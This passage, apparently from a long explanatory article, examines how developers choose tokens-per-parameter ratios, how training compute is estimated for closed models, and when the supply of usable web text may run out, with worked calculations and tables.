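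The Qwen rows in both tables are marked "up to" because Alibaba, the developer, gave the size of the corpus for each family and not the number of tokens each model processed. Developers often leave out that number. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which scores developers on what they disclose about pretraining, counts only data used to build the model, not data a developer acquired but never used. Other developers give no number at all. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), a study of outdated medical knowledge in language models, lists token counts for Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 but found none for GPT-4o or Mistral 24B.

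### The reasons developers gave

Meta's researchers gave the main reason for training longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends in their paper on Llama 1. They argued that the rule finds the best model for a training budget but leaves out the cost of running it, and they wanted the best model at each running cost. They also reported that their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens, about seven times the amount the rule gives for that size.

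Meta used both approaches for Llama 3. For the largest model, it fixed a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, ran its own isoFLOP experiments and chose 405 billion parameters as roughly compute-optimal. Czech and colleagues later found that those experiments pointed to too much text and too small a model. Meta deliberately trained the smaller models on far more text than was compute-optimal. It put the compute-optimal amount for the 8-billion-parameter model at about 200 billion tokens and used 75 times as many. It acknowledged that a larger model could match the small ones with less training compute, but preferred the small ones because they take less compute to run.

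Meta sized its 15-trillion-token corpus for the flagship model. Training the smaller models on the same text required only additional compute, and little of it. The 8-billion-parameter run took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, under 2% of the flagship's compute, and the 70-billion-parameter run took about 17%.

Meta also reported that its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models kept improving log-linearly up to 15 trillion tokens, meaning that each doubling of the text brought about the same gain. The Chinchilla formula predicts shrinking gains. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to 240 runs, these are the predicted gains for a model of any fixed size:

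| Doubling | Fall in loss |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 trillion tokens | 0.019 |
| 2 to 4 trillion | 0.015 |
| 4 to 8 trillion | 0.011 |
| 8 to 16 trillion | 0.009 |

Under the formula, each doubling brings a gain 22% smaller than the one before. Over two or three doublings, on noisy benchmarks, that would be hard to tell from a straight line, so Meta's report doesn't contradict the formula. The report is evidence against the idea that an 8-billion-parameter base model stops learning or gets worse somewhere before 2,000 tokens per parameter. It doesn't show how the same model would have responded to fine-tuning from an earlier checkpoint.

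Some developers were not trying to make the best possible model. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, trained every size of the model on the same text so that researchers could compare them, and Cerebras trained every Cerebras-GPT model at the Chinchilla ratio. Anyone surveying released models will misread these if they treat them as evidence of what developers think is best.

### What a record of choices leaves out

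The tables list developers' choices, and the reports sometimes show what they gained, but nobody trained the alternatives. A fair test of Llama 3 8B would compare it with something like a 34-billion-parameter model trained on the same data mixture, with the same predicted loss, and would include the cost of running each.

Comparing model generations doesn't isolate the effect of longer training. Llama 3 8B is far better than Llama 2 7B and was trained on 7.5 times as many tokens, but Meta also changed the mixture of text, improved its filtering and enlarged the vocabulary from about 32,000 tokens to 128,000. Some of the gain must come from the extra text, though how much is unknown.

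The agreement among developers is some evidence that long training makes economic sense, but weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. Huang and colleagues' median of 1,040 tokens per parameter for models of 1 to 10 billion parameters comes from many separate organisations with money at stake, and it would be odd if all of them were badly wrong about their own costs. But their choices are not fully independent, because developers read each other's reports and several set out to match a rival's benchmark scores at the same size. Developers will also train models of a popular size that runs on a laptop for a long time, regardless of what scaling laws imply is optimal.

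### Guessing compute from model size

For years a forecaster who knew only a model's parameter count could fill in the rest with the Chinchilla rule. If D = 20N, then C = 6ND becomes 120N². For Llama 3 8B the calculation goes wrong like this:

1. The guess is 120 × (8 × 10⁹)², or 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs.
2. The real figure is 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs.
3. The guess is too low by a factor of 94.

That factor is just the model's actual ratio divided by 20, or 1,875 / 20. The same shortcut fails in the opposite direction for models that predate Chinchilla:

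| Model | Actual compute (FLOPs) | Guess at 20 tokens per parameter | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 12 times too high |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 × 10²² | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 14 times too low |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 94 times too low |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 × 10²³ | 11 times too low |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too low |
| DeepSeek-V3, active parameters | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²³ | 20 times too low |
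| DeepSeek-V3, all parameters | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 16 times too high |

Llama 3 8B has about 1/22 as many parameters as GPT-3 but used more than twice as much compute to train. A chart of parameter counts over time would show a steep drop between the two models, even though training compute grew.

Estimating text from compute is safer than estimating compute from text. If a model has M tokens per parameter, then D = √(MC / 6), so an error in M affects the estimate only by its square root. Applying 20:1 to Llama 3 8B's compute gives 1.5 trillion tokens, which is too low by a factor of about ten, compared with a factor of 94 for the reverse estimate. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the same assumption gives 11 trillion tokens against a true 15.6 trillion. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) made this kind of estimate for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini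 Ultra, whose developers never published the amount of text. Outside estimates put the training compute of both models at around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which at 20:1 means about 13 trillion tokens. The method is reasonable for flagships, which tend to be close to the balance point, and poor for small models.

### Models whose makers publish nothing

Outside estimates now matter more because the strongest models come from companies that disclose neither N nor D. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and that many of these are the newest leading models. When a developer hasn't published its compute, Epoch AI estimates it from hardware and hours of use or from the number of training updates, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. The highest estimate is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about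 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOPs.

Some outsiders start from a model's size instead. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) describes a method that estimates a closed model's parameter count by asking it about obscure facts, since a model with more parameters can store more of them. This fits Roberts and colleagues' finding that factual tasks favour larger models. Converting the parameter count to compute still requires assuming a ratio M of training tokens to parameters. Since C = 6MN², a size estimate that is 40% too high nearly doubles the compute estimate, and any error in M multiplies that error.

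Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the training compute of Anthropic's models have typically been too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that companies use pretraining loss to decide when to slow down. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, including some that set performance records, and Kaplan attributes this to fast algorithmic progress.

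In an earlier correction, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars (Willison, 2025).

One outside estimator showed the working. The day after Kaplan's post, a thread on the forum LessWrong started by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, drew a reply from Vladimir Nesov, who had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Nesov had assumed a mixture-of-experts model with 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each of them. The revised guess is 450 billion and 60. Nesov's two pairs of figures can be put through the formula:

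| | First guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOPs) | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 × 10²⁶ |

Halving the ratio accounts for a factor of two and the smaller model for another factor of 2.1. Both changes are guesses made to fit a new ceiling, and Nesov also changed assumptions about the number format and how busy the chips were. Many combinations of assumptions fit the same public facts, so the revision doesn't reveal the true ratio.

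Nesov also wrote that companies seem to continue pretraining models they have already released. One version may be near the balance point, and the next may be past it because it has the same number of parameters but has trained on more text. A table that gives one ratio of tokens to parameters for a whole model family may therefore stop being very useful.

The error matters for AI policy. backslashN argued that cheaper frontier training would undermine proposed international agreements to monitor AI development through large concentrations of chips, because smaller, unmonitored clusters could reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute those capabilities need, and noted that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, so the strongest ones could have used more.

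Even a correct figure for pretraining compute is a weaker guide to ability than it was when Hoffmann and colleagues wrote. Radar Digital, using Kaplan's data, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, and it attributes the difference to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. These comparisons are rough because the companies measure loss on different text and the tests used different settings.

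Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's base models on a fixed set of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A scaling law with fixed constants gives ever smaller gains from steady growth in compute, so it can't produce this speed-up by itself. Either compute jumped, or the constants changed because of better methods or better text. A forecaster who fits a curve to one generation of models should expect to refit it for the next.

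### Why attention moved from parameters to text

In 2020 and 2021, developers advertised parameter counts, which made sense under the 2020 scaling laws because those laws gave little weight to the amount of training text. A future developer might have 5 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, about 50 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. For that much compute, the 2020 formula of Kaplan and colleagues gives a model of some 2,000 trillion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens, less text than Meta used for Llama 3. They expected their rule to break down long before that size. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model of 20 trillion parameters on about 400 trillion tokens.

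A hundredfold difference in the need for text made its supply a serious constraint. Villalobos and colleagues mention that the blogger Nostalgebraist argued in 2022 that high-quality text would soon hold the field back, and that in 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of progress stalling for lack of data at 10%.

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) was the first detailed forecast, published eight months after the Chinchilla paper. It predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality language data before 2026 and low-quality data between 2030 and 2050. The first date has passed, and developers are still training on larger corpora than before. The forecast was wrong mostly because of where it drew the line between high and low quality. Later work found that carefully filtered web pages can make better training text than collections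 of books and articles, so much of the data classed as low-quality turned out to be usable.

### How much text there is

Researchers still use the 2024 estimate by Villalobos and colleagues. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites the earlier forecasts as motivation for its experiments.

1. They estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, with a range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.
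2. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes. Multiplying the central figures gives 440 trillion tokens. With the uncertainty in each figure included, the median is 510 trillion, and the 95% range runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
3. Much of this is junk. From experiments on filtering, they judged that between 10% and 40% of the text left after removing duplicates is good enough to use.
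4. A developer can repeat text. They allowed repetition to multiply the stock by up to five, below the 15 or so implied by the best-known formula for repeated text.

Epoch AI estimates an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The headline figure of 510 trillion tokens includes repeats. Applying step 3 directly to it leaves between 51 trillion and 204 trillion distinct, usable tokens. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are between 7% and 29% of that, and the 36 trillion in the Qwen3 corpus are between 18% and 71%. These shares overstate how much of the usable text a corpus has used if it includes licensed, private or machine-written text, which the estimate leaves out.

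The paper estimates other stocks too:

| Source | Tokens, central estimate |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl, the public archive behind most open corpora | 130 trillion |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion |
| Whole web, including pages that search engines can't reach | 3,100 trillion |
| Images, converted to an equivalent in text | 300 trillion |
| Video, converted the same way | 1,350 trillion |

Most of the data in the third row is on social networks and in private messages. Villalobos and colleagues think developers are unlikely to use much of it, because of privacy law, its low quality and the number of companies that control it. If they did, that would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half.

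### When the text runs out

To project demand, the same researchers averaged two forecasts. One extends the historical growth in corpus size, 2.4-fold a year, from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other projects training compute and converts it to an amount of text, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. In the median projection, demand reaches the effective stock in 2028, and most of the projected range falls between 2026 and 2032. Training a model at that point would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOPs.

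Two years on, growth in compute is still consistent with the projection. If the compute estimate for GPT-6 Astra is right and compute keeps growing at the 4.3-fold a year that Our World in Data gives for notable models, the largest run will reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOPs in mid-2029. Training corpora, where their sizes are published, are growing more slowly than projected. At the projected 2.4-fold a year, the largest should have had roughly 45 trillion tokens when GLM-5 came out in February 2026, but GLM-5 had 28.5 trillion. This is weak evidence because the companies with the most compute don't publish the sizes of their corpora.

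If flagship models were overtrained fivefold from 2025 on, the text shortage would arrive about a year earlier, at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOPs. By the square-root rule, a model overtrained fivefold, defined as having 100 tokens per parameter, uses 2.2 times as much text as a compute-optimal model with the same compute. The far larger token-to-parameter ratios of small models hardly matter here, since those models reuse text that the developer already has. Forecasts of text supply should therefore use the flagship's ratio rather than the model family's average.

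The assumed ratio matters more for today's largest runs. If GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOPs had all gone into pretraining a dense model, it would have needed about 56 trillion tokens at 20 per parameter and 125 trillion at 100. Both fall inside the estimated range of distinct, usable web text, and if the true amount is near the bottom of that range, the developer would have to repeat text. The real token count is probably lower because Epoch AI's compute totals include post-training, but it would be higher again if the model is a mixture of experts with many tokens per active parameter.

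Villalobos and colleagues didn't expect a shortage of web text to stop progress. They were most hopeful about training on text generated by models, which had worked well where software can check the results, as in mathematics and programming, but had mixed results elsewhere. OpenAI's models alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Paying people to write is less promising, since ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year but cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

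If Kaplan is right that better methods have allowed new records with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, forecasts based on chip purchases may also overstate how fast demand for text will grow. A dense model trained with 10²⁶ FLOPs needs 18 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio and 41 trillion at five times that ratio. Both figures are below the low estimate of usable web text.
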